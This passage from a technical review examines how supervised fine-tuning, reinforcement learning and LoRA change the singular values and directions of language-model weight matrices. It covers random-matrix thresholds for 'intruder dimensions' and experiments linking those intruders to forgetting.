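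He and Cao present this matching as a law of post-training. Yet any small update to a matrix would produce much the same pattern. Let P = U₀ᵀΔWV₀ be the update written in terms of the pre-trained directions, so that P_ij is the part that maps input direction j to output direction i. To first order, the angles by which direction i turns towards direction j are

output: (σ_iP_ji + σ_jP_ij) / (σ_i² − σ_j²)

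input: (σ_jP_ji + σ_iP_ij) / (σ_i² − σ_j²).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (P_ji − P_ij)/(σ_i + σ_j). A narrow gap between σ_i and σ_j makes both rotations large, but the gap cancels out of their difference. So even large rotations are nearly equal when the update is small compared with the singular values.

In another experiment, He and Cao broke the match by combining the new output directions with the old input directions in the attention matrices. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four tests. Rotating the input directions to match again brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct back to 84.5% on GSM8K, close to its original 85.1%. They conclude that the rotations encode what the model learned in post-training.

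The first two-by-two example suggests a simpler explanation. The real update changed the matrix by only 1% of its norm, but combining the new output directions with the old input directions changes it by 55%. This mismatch does far more damage than undoing the fine-tuning would. The experiment shows that the directions need to stay paired, but it can't show that the rotations contain the new skills.

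### The cost of rotation and rescaling

Rotating singular directions takes an update of the same order of magnitude as changing singular values by a comparable fraction. This doesn't support the proposed explanation that singular values stay stable because rotation needs a smaller update. Increasing σ_i by a fraction η requires an update with squared norm η²σ_i². Turning the output directions u_i and u_j by a small angle θ within their plane requires about θ²(σ_i² + σ_j²). For nearly equal singular values, turning the two directions by 0.01 radians therefore requires about twice the squared norm of raising one singular value by 1%.

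If the input directions turn by the same angle as the output directions, the squared norm of the weight change is 2θ²(σ_i − σ_j)², which approaches zero as the singular values approach each other. When the singular values are that close, the rotation hardly changes the matrix, so it can't add much to what the model can do.

A better explanation is that few of the update's entries affect the singular values. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets out that, to first order, the change in σ_i is the diagonal entry P_ii. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 diagonal entries and almost 16.8 million others. An update that favoured no entry would have only 1/4,096 of its squared norm on the diagonal, so the singular values would barely change even without any pressure to preserve them.

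Qi and colleagues measured how much of each update is reshaping, the diagonal of P, and how much is rotation, the rest of P. Rectangular matrices also allow a third part, routing, which involves directions outside the spans of the pre-trained ones. Reshaping accounted for at most 1.1% of the squared norm in nine of the eleven SFT updates, and for 15% and 20% in the other two. It accounted for at most 3.3% in every RL update.

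He and Cao's equation has no term for routing, the part of an update outside the pre-trained spans, which made up 26% to 59% of the updates. Qi and colleagues found that the split between rotation and routing mostly depends on the shapes of the matrices. Each layer of OLMo-2-7B has four square attention matrices and three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, so a random update would put (4 + 3 × 0.37)/7 = 73% inside the pre-trained spans on average. The measured figure was 73% to 74% for both SFT and RL. The share outside those spans is therefore not evidence that training favours new directions more than a random update would.

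They then tested whether the diagonal part matters for performance by removing it from the updates of 25 training steps, each of which had raised the average score on five mathematics tests by at least one point. In 24 of them, the score without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. For the seven steps that gained less than 4.3 points, this is weak evidence that the diagonal part doesn't matter. The evidence is much stronger for MiMo-7B, which SFT raised from 9.6% to 65.6% and which scored 66.8% without the diagonal part.

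The exception was the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which fell from 49.2% to 28.9%. Removing a random part of the same size left it at 44.2%. Qi and colleagues attribute the exception to heavy distillation. A more specific possible explanation is the 36% increase in W_O that He and Cao found in the same model, because a uniform rescaling lies entirely on the diagonal. Removing only the W_O part would test this.

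For Qwen3-8B after SFT, removing the diagonal part of the change lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2, so a large diagonal change isn't necessarily important. In the remaining models, the diagonal part was so small that neither removal had much effect. Those cases show that the gains don't require changes in singular values, but they don't show that such changes are less useful than others of the same size.

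### Reinforcement learning and the principal directions

*ISO* gives the clearest measurements of how RL changes singular values. Zhu and colleagues divide the change in singular values, ‖σ(W) − σ(W₀)‖, by the norm of the weight change. For a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio is about 2% after more than 3,000 RLVR updates, and 32% for the SFT that produced the model RLVR started from.

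For matrices of these sizes, an update with no preferred direction would give roughly 1% to 3%, so the 2% doesn't mean that RL avoids changing singular values. Zhu and colleagues compare RL and SFT using a score that equals 1 for such an update. RL scored 1.02 to 1.35, depending on the matrix type, and SFT scored 89 to 1,364. They conclude that RL has no strong extra tendency to preserve the spectrum.

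They also show that RL can improve a model without changing its singular values. When they restored the original values after training, most of the gains remained. In a separate experiment, they fixed the singular values of Qwen3-4B-Base from the start and trained only the singular directions. After 400 updates, the model averaged 47.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.8% for the best ordinary run with AdamW, a standard optimiser.

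*The Path Not Taken* makes the stronger claim that RL steers away from principal directions. Zhu and colleagues found that RL rotated the leading subspaces less than SFT did and changed the singular values less. They measured this in Qwen3-8B, in the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model, and in versions of Qwen3-14B-Base trained separately with SFT and RL to similar mathematics scores. They found the same pattern in models trained as agents and in models trained from human preferences.

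Their more detailed evidence concerns individual weights, not singular directions. They rebuild each matrix from its leading singular directions and call the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

Rounding could produce some of this pattern. The models store weights in bfloat16, where the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.00006 near 0.01 to about 0.008 near 1. The same small update can therefore change a small weight and leave a large one unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT, and that most of this sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. They argue that rounding only makes an existing bias more visible, because the optimiser keeps its running values at higher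 precision.

To show that RL's bias toward certain weight positions comes from the pre-trained weights, the researchers rotated the matrices in two layers without changing the model's function. In those layers, the positions RL changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only at chance level. This rules out a bias tied to fixed positions in the architecture. But rotation changes what every entry in a matrix represents, so the overlap would probably fall to chance even if singular directions had nothing to do with the bias.

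Experiments that train only selected weights support this more directly. When Zhu and colleagues restricted RL to the principal half of the weights, the model learned worse than with any other selection they tried. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary RL. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the leading singular directions, gave no clear advantage over LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. Principal weights therefore seem to be a poor place to concentrate RL updates, at least in the mathematics tasks tested.

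### How supervised and reinforcement training differ

The contrast in spectra depends heavily on which SFT models a study chooses. *ISO* takes its 32% figure from the distilled 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, and *The Path Not Taken* uses that model and Qwen3-8B as two of its three examples. These are the two models in which Qi and colleagues found an unusually large diagonal part. Most of their other SFT updates had diagonal shares as small as those of RL updates. Large changes in singular values therefore occur in some intensive SFT runs but are not typical of SFT.

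RL and SFT differ more consistently in the size of their updates. Qi and colleagues found that, in pipelines where RL follows SFT, the norm of the RL update was between 0.004 and 0.17 times that of the SFT update. A smaller update will usually rotate directions less, whatever the training method.

Qwen3-14B is an apparent counterexample. They report SFT and RL updates of almost equal size, about 8% of the weights' norm, with a cosine of 0.98 between their rotation parts. They conclude that the training method hardly affects the direction of an update if the data and computing budget are the same. However, they list the starting model as Qwen3-14B, which has already had post-training, while *The Path Not Taken* lists Qwen3-14B-Base. If the starting model was Qwen3-14B-Base, both measured updates include the difference between those two models, which would make the updates look alike. *The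 Path Not Taken* found that 68% of the RL model's weights were identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base, which is hard to reconcile with an 8% update. This pair is not good evidence about SFT and RL until someone checks the starting model.

RL updates also tend to be more concentrated. In OLMo-3-7B, the average stable rank was 200 for the SFT update and 26 for the later RL update. At a stable rank of 26, the leading direction holds about 4% of the squared norm, so the RL update is far from rank one. It is also far from random noise, which would have a stable rank of about 1,000 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

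Where RL followed SFT, the rotation parts of the two updates were almost perpendicular. In six of the twelve pairs, the cosine was slightly negative, by more than chance would explain. Qi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that RL partly reverses the rotations from SFT. But with a cosine of −0.008 and 0.17 times the norm of the SFT update, an RL update would undo only about 0.1% of the SFT update.

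## Theory: when a low-rank update becomes a new leading direction

Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, suggests that a matrix gains a new leading direction when a single component of the update is stronger than a critical value. That value depends on the singular values the matrix already has. The overall size of the update does not by itself determine whether a new direction appears. This may explain why some full fine-tuning updates hardly changed the singular values, despite having more than a quarter of the norm of the original weights, while LoRA gave many matrices intruder dimensions.

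### The toy account

Shuttleworth and colleagues sketch the simplest version of this idea in an appendix. They add λvvᵀ to a weight matrix, where v is a random vector and λ exceeds the matrix's largest singular value, σ₁. Since v is nearly perpendicular to every existing singular direction, they expect the new matrix to have an intruder dimension.

This account is exact if v is a unit vector that the matrix maps to zero and that is perpendicular to all of the matrix's outputs. The new matrix then keeps all its old non-zero singular values and directions, and gains the direction v with singular value λ. The new direction ranks first if λ is greater than σ₁. It ranks in the top ten, the range covered by the intruder counts, if λ is greater than the old tenth singular value.

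A full-rank matrix has no such v, because its singular directions span the whole space. It already stretches every v by some amount, which adds to the update's effect, so a weaker update can become the leading direction.

### The critical strength in a random matrix

A large n by n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n has singular values that fill the range from 0 to 2, called the bulk. Suppose θuvᵀ is added to it, where u and v are unit vectors chosen independently of the matrix. The random matrix maps v to a vector of length about 1 that is almost perpendicular to u, so the new matrix maps v to a vector of length about √(θ² + 1). At θ = 1.8, this length is about 2.06, so the largest singular value is above 2 even though θ is below 2.

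The input that the new matrix stretches most is not exactly v. Using that input instead of v lowers the critical strength to exactly 1, half of what the toy account requires.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved the original form of this result. They considered M samples of N variables whose true variance is 1 in all but a few directions, and asked how large the variance in those few must be to affect the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. When M = N, that eigenvalue tends to 4 as long as no true variance exceeds 2. A direction with a variance of 1.5 therefore does not change this limit, while a variance of 3 raises it to 4.5. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. A variance of ℓ corresponds to adding a component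 of strength θ = √(ℓ − 1), so the critical variance of 2 corresponds to θ = 1.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended the result to the singular values of rectangular matrices, and to random matrices with other distributions of singular values. For the square Gaussian matrix, the largest singular value stays at 2 until θ reaches 1 and then equals θ + 1/θ. The squared cosine between the leading output direction and u is 1 − 1/θ² above the critical strength and zero below it:

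| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At θ = 2, the new leading direction is 30 degrees from u, so three quarters of its squared length lies along u. The remaining quarter is spread across thousands of other directions, so the new direction would easily pass the test for an intruder. The table also fits Shuttleworth and colleagues' observation that intruders grew gradually and kept rotating during training.

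For n = 4,096, the random matrix has a Frobenius norm of 64, and the update in this example (θ = 2) has only 3% of that. If an update of the same norm were split evenly over 16 perpendicular directions, each would have a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5, and none would separate from the bulk.

Even a much larger update adds no separate leading direction if it is spread across sufficiently many directions. Suppose the update is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with 29% of the original matrix's norm, which is more than nine times the norm of the θ = 2 update. The sum is again a Gaussian matrix with slightly higher variance, and the bulk of its singular values ends at 2.08 instead of 2.

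However, even though this large update is spread out, it would turn the leading directions far from where they started, because the singular values near the top of a random matrix are so close together. Some of the resulting directions could then count as intruders under the cosine test, although no singular value has separated from the bulk.

The critical strength depends on the whole spectrum. If all the singular values of a square matrix equal 1, as in a random rotation, there is no critical strength. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that a component of any strength θ produces a singular value of (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2, which is 1.05 for θ = 0.1. A positive critical strength requires the singular values to thin out towards the top of the bulk, as in the Gaussian case.

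Their theorem assumes that the update's directions are random with respect to the matrix, and that the update's rank stays fixed as the matrix grows. Either assumption may fail for LoRA. Training computes each gradient using the existing weights, so the update depends on them, and a rank of 256 is not negligible in a matrix with 4,096 rows.

### A threshold for each weight matrix

In *Intruder Dimensions*, a student course project, Khodabandeh and Heidari Advary (2025) made an early attempt to apply this theory to intruders. They modelled the pre-trained weights as independent random numbers and did not test the result on trained models. They placed the critical strength at the edge of the bulk, which would be 2 in the example above, but their own derivation gives 1.

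Xie and Alanwar instead use the measured singular values of each weight matrix. Their preprint dates from July 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. They write the fine-tuned matrix as W + sγBA, where γ = α/r is the usual LoRA scaling factor and s is an adjustable strength. Setting s = 0 gives the pre-trained weights, and s = 1 gives the weights that training produced. The intruder threshold s* is the lowest strength at which the matrix has an intruder dimension.

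They start from an equation that holds exactly for any matrix W and any rank-one update θuvᵀ. Let W have n rows and at least as many columns, with singular values σᵢ and singular directions uᵢ and vᵢ. A number z that is not already a singular value of W is a singular value of W + θuvᵀ if

(X(z) − 1/θ)² = Φ_u(z) Φ_v(z),

where

Φ_u(z) = Σᵢ (u·uᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Φ_v(z) = Σᵢ (v·vᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²) + ‖v⊥‖²/z

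X(z) = Σᵢ (u·uᵢ)(v·vᵢ) σᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²),

and v⊥ is the part of v outside the span of the input directions vᵢ. The dot products are cosines, because all these vectors have length one.

If u = u₁ and v = v₁, the equation's solution is z = σ₁ + θ, so the update strengthens the leading direction without adding a new one. If W maps v to zero and u is perpendicular to all of W's outputs, the solution is z = θ, as in the toy account.

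Xie and Alanwar then assume that u and v are in generic position, meaning that they are no closer to some pre-trained directions than to others. Each squared cosine is then close to its average, which is 1/n for u. The products in X(z) have random signs and roughly cancel. For a square matrix, Φ_u and Φ_v both become

φ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²),

and the exact equation reduces to φ(z) = 1/θ. For a rectangular matrix with m columns and c = n/m, the condition is D(z) = 1/θ², where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]. This is the condition that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived, applied to the singular values of one actual matrix.

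D(z) falls steadily towards zero as z increases beyond σ₁. A solution above a chosen point z₀ therefore exists only if θ exceeds

θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2).

The strongest component of the scaled LoRA update has strength sγσ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. Setting this equal to θ̄ gives the threshold:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

For example, if θ̄ = 3, γ = 2 and σ₁(BA) = 1, then s* = 1.5. The trained matrix would have no intruder, but making the update 50% stronger would produce one.

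### Where to evaluate the formula

Because a real matrix has a finite list of singular values, the first term of φ is infinite at z = σ₁. Setting z₀ = σ₁ would therefore make θ̄ zero for every matrix, which is consistent with the fact that even a tiny generic update can raise the largest singular value slightly. Such an update doesn't create a meaningfully new direction, so Xie and Alanwar use z₀ = σ₁(1 + ε), with a small positive ε.

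They tested how much the choice of ε matters by varying it from 0.0001 to 0.03. In five autoregressive models, the highest value of θ̄ was typically 2.2 to 2.4 times the lowest. The ratio was 3.4 to 4.3 in FLAN-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. They had decided to abandon the prediction if the median ratio exceeded 10. An artificial spectrum with half its singular values within 0.5% of the largest gave a ratio of 22.7.

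The real spectra are therefore suitable for this kind of prediction. However, the choice of ε can change θ̄ by more than a factor of two, which is the largest error Xie and Alanwar allow between a correct prediction and the measured threshold.

Xie and Alanwar also had to choose whether to base their prediction on the largest singular value, σ₁, or on the edge of the bulk. The two are far apart in matrices where a few singular values are far above the rest. In the attention output matrices of OLMo-2-7B, σ₁ was 3.7 times the edge of the bulk. A new direction can enter the top ten of such a matrix without passing σ₁, and intruders there typically appeared at about a third of the predicted strength. They therefore calculated a second prediction from the edge of the bulk, but kept the one based on σ₁ as their main prediction.

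### Testing the prediction

The main test covered 18 adapters (sets of trained LoRA matrices) for seven base models. For each adapted weight matrix, Xie and Alanwar varied s over a hundredfold range in 25 steps and recorded where the first intruder appeared, using the usual definition with a cosine threshold of 0.5 and the top ten directions. This produced 9,840 scans.

The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices, on average across the adapters. The average Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and measured thresholds, was 0.66. Both results met the criteria Xie and Alanwar had set, which were at least 70% and 0.6. They wrote these criteria into their analysis code before running the scans but didn't use an outside registry, so nobody else can confirm that the criteria came first.

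The 82% figure weights each adapter equally. OLMoE has 3,136 matrices per adapter, so it accounts for almost two-thirds of the scans, and its success rates were 98% and 99%. Weighting every scan equally would give about 91% overall, but only 78% for the other six models.

A high success rate is less impressive when the thresholds within an adapter are similar. Xie and Alanwar compared their formula with two simpler predictors, and with a combination of the σ₁ and bulk-edge versions:

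| Predictor | Within a factor of two | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula, based on σ₁ | 82% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's median threshold for every matrix | 83% | none |
| Toy condition, with σ₁ in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean of the two versions of the formula | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant predictor did slightly better than the main formula on the factor-of-two test, so the 82% is weak evidence for the theory. Xie and Alanwar accept this and put more weight on the ranking. The constant predictor isn't a usable alternative to the formula, because it can't rank the matrices within an adapter and calculating the median requires the scans it is supposed to replace.

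Yet the toy condition ranked the matrices better than the main random-matrix formula, which improved only the absolute scale of the predictions. The combined version did better on both measures. Its two components were fixed in advance, but Xie and Alanwar chose to combine them after seeing how each performed on their own adapters.

The formula also helps identify which matrices have an intruder at s = 1. In the 14 adapters with both kinds of matrix, the mean AUC was 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen matrix with an intruder had a lower predicted threshold than a randomly chosen matrix without one about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the constant predictor could do no better, so this is better evidence for the formula than the factor-of-two score. An AUC for the toy condition would help show how much of the success comes from the random-matrix calculation.

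The best check on the combined version comes from six adapters that other people had trained and posted on Hugging Face, which played no part in choosing it. They had ranks from 16 to 64 and included a Bengali instruction model and a medical question-answering model. The main formula was within a factor of two for 81% of their matrices, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 99.7% and 0.90 for the combined version. In a second batch of tests, again with expected outcomes written down beforehand, the main formula had similar success rates on eight more base models and three more tasks.

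### Training settings and the threshold

In the formula, θ̄ depends only on the pre-trained weights, while the rank, learning rate and data affect γσ₁(BA), the strength of the update's largest component. Raising the rank can increase or decrease this strength, depending on how α and the learning rate change with it, which helps explain why studies found such different effects of rank.

Xie and Alanwar varied the rank from 8 to 256 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the strongest component ranged from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold. At r = 256, halving the learning rate raised the median measured threshold from s = 0.65 to s = 1.49 and reduced the share of matrices with an intruder from 91% to 27%.

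The formula correctly predicts whether these changes are increases or decreases, but it predicts too few intruders. Over the same range of ranks, it predicted intruders in 26% to 55% of the Mistral matrices, while the measured share was 49% to 91%.

### Why real intruders appear early

The theory misses some intruders because real updates typically create them at a lower strength than it predicts, by a factor of about 1.2 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 in Llama and OLMo-2. The predicted strength was too high in 22 of 24 adapters, including those trained by others. The spacing of the scans can't explain this, because a coarse scan can only make an intruder seem to appear at a higher strength than it really does.

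Xie and Alanwar looked for the cause by replacing the random-position assumption with measurements. Across 3,992 scans, the median measured threshold was 0.80 times the predicted one. Using the actual cosines between the update's strongest component and the pre-trained directions raised this ratio to 0.90. When they calculated a threshold for every component of the update and took whichever came first, the ratio rose to 0.95, leaving an error smaller than one step of the scan. Including the product term X(z), which was positive in exactly half the cases, made the predictions worse.

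Their name for the early appearance, anti-alignment bias, is misleading. In the exact equation, the weights z/(z² − σᵢ²) are largest for strong pre-trained directions. Without the product term, the measured cosines can lower the predicted threshold only if the update has more of its length along strong directions, or less outside the pre-trained span, than a random update would. The first possibility would agree with the finding by Hu's group that the update in GPT-3 was slightly closer than chance to the leading directions of the weights. A component that overlaps modestly with many strong directions can separate more easily without resembling any one of them.

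### Synthetic updates: concentration and position

Trained updates differ in many ways at once, so Xie and Alanwar built five kinds of synthetic update for about 24 weight matrices from Qwen to separate the effect of concentration from that of position. Each update had a Frobenius norm of 2θ̄ at s = 1, so an update along a single random direction should reach the threshold at s = 0.5.

| Strength of the update | Position | Result |
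|---|---|---|
| In one direction | Random | Intruder in every matrix, at a median of s = 0.50 |
| In one direction | Along leading pre-trained directions | No intruder at any strength |
| In one direction | Along weaker pre-trained directions | New outlying singular value at about s = 0.50, but no intruder |
| Spread over 16 directions | Random | Intruders at about three times the strength needed for one direction |
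| Spread out | Along leading pre-trained directions | No intruder at any strength |

The updates along pre-trained directions show that a large singular value does not by itself make a direction an intruder. Such an update can make an existing direction the strongest in the matrix, but that direction's cosine with the original stays high. An intruder needs a strong component that matches no single pre-trained direction.

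Spreading the random update over 16 directions made each component a quarter as strong. If the components acted independently and each matched the average case, intruders would appear when the update was four times as strong. They appeared when it was three times as strong, because with 16 components, one is more likely to cross the threshold early.

These results confirm that the theory works on the spectra of real weight matrices when its assumption about position is true. They come from one model family and can't show how closely trained updates meet that assumption. Real intruders appear early, which suggests that the assumption is a reasonable approximation, with an error of 20% to 50%.

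### Why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders

Xie and Alanwar use the same threshold, θ̄, to explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured how widely each full fine-tuning update spreads with the participation ratio, which equals k when k directions share the strength equally. The ratio was about 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B. After they removed the part of the update along leading pre-trained directions, the strongest remaining component had a median of 0.005θ̄ in Qwen and 0.008θ̄ in Llama, and it was below the threshold in all 420 matrices. They conclude that LoRA crosses the threshold by concentrating a comparable amount of change in far fewer directions.

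The rank limit contributes to this concentration, but it can't explain intruders at high rank. An update of rank r must have a component with at least 1/√r of its norm, which is a quarter at r = 16 but only a sixteenth at r = 256. An update spread evenly over 385 directions has about a twentieth of its norm in each, so a LoRA update spread evenly over 256 directions would be hardly more concentrated than full fine-tuning.

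The singular values of a LoRA update are usually far from equal. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the effective rank of updates to RoBERTa, which uses the spread of an update's singular values to estimate how many directions it covers. Effective rank was consistently above 400 for full fine-tuning, but below 50 for LoRA at r = 768, the full width of the model, with α fixed at 8. At that rank, LoRA can represent any update to a square matrix, so the concentration must come from how LoRA trains. With α = 8, they also found intruders at every rank, including r = 64, where α = 2r had produced few or none.

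The optimiser also affects how concentrated an update is. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) reports the singular values of individual training steps for GPT-2 Small at r = 128. With AdamW, the steps had almost the maximum possible rank but a low stable rank, so a few directions dominated. With Muon, an optimiser designed to make the singular values of each step more equal, the steps were spread over more directions. This suggests that some of the concentration seen in LoRA comes from AdamW and is not inherent to low-rank updates, although the total update from a training run could be more or less concentrated than its individual steps.

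The full updates also stayed below the threshold because they were small, not only because they were dispersed. If an update's participation ratio is 385, its norm is at most √385 ≈ 20 times its strongest component. This limits the norm to about 0.1θ̄ for Qwen, and the same calculation gives 0.15θ̄ for Llama. These estimates assume that the part of the update along leading pre-trained directions, which the measurement left out, was no stronger than the rest. If so, even concentrating the whole update in one random direction would typically not have produced an intruder.

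The LoRA updates were evidently larger. For Llama trained on mathematics at r = 256, the median measured threshold was s = 1.74. Allowing for intruders appearing early, the strongest component was typically about 0.4 to 0.6 of θ̄, which is more than the estimated norm of the whole update from full fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of concentration, although the synthetic updates show that concentration matters when the norm is fixed.

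A better comparison would use full fine-tuning updates as large as the LoRA ones. The SFT update to OLMo-3-7B is a good candidate because its norm was a quarter of the original weights' and its average stable rank was 200. Based on these averages, its largest singular value would be about a fifth of the original matrix's, which is much closer to the range where the formula predicts new directions.

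## Interventions: what happens when the new directions are scaled down

A new leading direction may be harmless. To test whether intruder dimensions make a model forget, researchers compared the number of intruders with the amount of forgetting, then changed the intruders' strength in trained models. They measured forgetting as worse prediction of ordinary text or lower scores on unrelated tests. None of these experiments measured refusal.

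### The correlation between intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with LoRA at r = 8 and several learning rates. During training, they recorded the number of intruders, the test accuracy and the loss on a sample of pre-training text. The Spearman correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pre-training text was 0.971. For LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics and code, the correlation between intruders and forgetting was 0.59. The correlations with test accuracy were −0.34 and −0.32, neither statistically significant.

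The p-values imply only 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, and many of these are checkpoints from the same training run. That is too few to rule out a moderate negative relationship between intruders and accuracy. A higher learning rate and longer training also make the whole update larger, so the intruders could be a side effect of whatever causes the forgetting.

### Scaling one direction in each matrix

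To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth's group changed the trained weights directly:

W_λ = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ.

The strongest intruder in the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW has output direction u, input direction v and singular value σ, so it contributes uσvᵀ to the matrix. Adding (λ − 1)uσvᵀ changes that contribution to λuσvᵀ and leaves the other singular values and directions the same. At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0.3 the intruder keeps 30% of its singular value, and at λ = 0 it is removed. The researchers scaled only the strongest intruder in each matrix and left matrices without intruders unchanged.

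The table gives some of the results. QQP is the duplicate-question task and FEVER is the fact-verification task. Forgetting is the rise in pre-training loss that fine-tuning caused. All changes are relative to the unmodified fine-tuned model.

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
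| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 8 | +1.3% | −9.7% | −1.0% | −15.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

The most favourable result is for MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, at r = 256. Setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%, or about one of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test. At r = 16, the same setting reduced accuracy by 15%. Intruders therefore contribute to the task in some models, although weakening them slightly usually reduces accuracy very little.

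Slight weakening may work so well partly because forgetting and learning grow at different rates as an update gets larger. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) approximates forgetting by the square of an update's effect on pre-training inputs, and improvement on the new task by a term proportional to the update. Under these approximations, shrinking a component of the update to 70% of its size removes 51% of the forgetting it causes on its own, but only 30% of its contribution to the task. This would be true of any component, whether or not it had created an intruder.

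Removing an intruder completely (λ = 0) also removes part of the pre-trained matrix, because uσvᵀ contains some of it. In the Gaussian example with θ = 2, the new direction has a singular value of 2.5, but the original matrix already had a strength of about 1.3 along the same output direction. Losing part of the pre-trained matrix may be why λ = 0.1 reduced forgetting slightly less than λ = 0.3 did in all three RoBERTa models with r = 1.

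As a control, the researchers scaled a neighbouring pre-trained direction with a similar singular value in the RoBERTa models. Weakening it increased forgetting and lowered accuracy more than weakening the intruder did, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening any strong direction. Strengthening the intruder by 50% also increased forgetting, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. But Shuttleworth and colleagues also describe LoRA's forgetting as vastly localised to the intruders, which their results don't support. In eleven of the twelve models they report, scaling down the top intruders removed less than half of the forgetting. Weaker intruders in the same matrices might account for some of the rest. The control scaled down the neighbouring direction, which pre-training had tuned, so it doesn't show whether intruders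 cause more forgetting than other parts of the fine-tuning update. Scaling down the whole update by a comparable amount would have tested this.

### Why LoRA usually forgets less, but can forget more

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, although one might expect it to forget more if intruders cause forgetting. The paper measures forgetting in LLaMA2-7B models by their average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, this score fell to 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at r = 64. After 16 epochs on mathematics, the two methods were nearly equal, with 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at r = 256.

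LoRA at low rank also learned less, which could explain why it forgot less. When Biderman and colleagues compared models that had learned about the same amount, LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, while full fine-tuning had a slight advantage on mathematics. The RoBERTa experiments support LoRA more clearly, since with α = 2r it forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks at similar accuracy.

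Liu and colleagues dispute that LoRA has an inherent advantage over full fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate for both methods and compared how much each checkpoint had learned and forgotten. In GPT-2 small, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This result depended on fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pre-training, and full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent forgot far more. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for LLaMA2-7B on mathematics.

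The two studies are compatible. Biderman's group used the learning rate at which each method learned best, and Liu's group reproduced their result by doing the same. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning, like LoRA, learns less and forgets less. But the only large-model test in Liu's study was on mathematics, where Biderman's study had already found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning. For code, the evidence against LoRA comes only from GPT-2 small.

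Other recent comparisons of full fine-tuning and LoRA give mixed results. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), both methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about the same number of new answers. On medical questions, the model forgot 264 answers with full fine-tuning and 286 with LoRA. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large advantage for LoRA in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite images, LoRA retained 86.4% of the accuracy on an unrelated image test, while full fine-tuning retained 41.2%. On the satellite images, LoRA reached 95.2% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 97.2%. These figures are for settings chosen by performance on the new task. Changing only the learning rate varied the accuracy retained by full fine-tuning between 3.7% and 55.0%.

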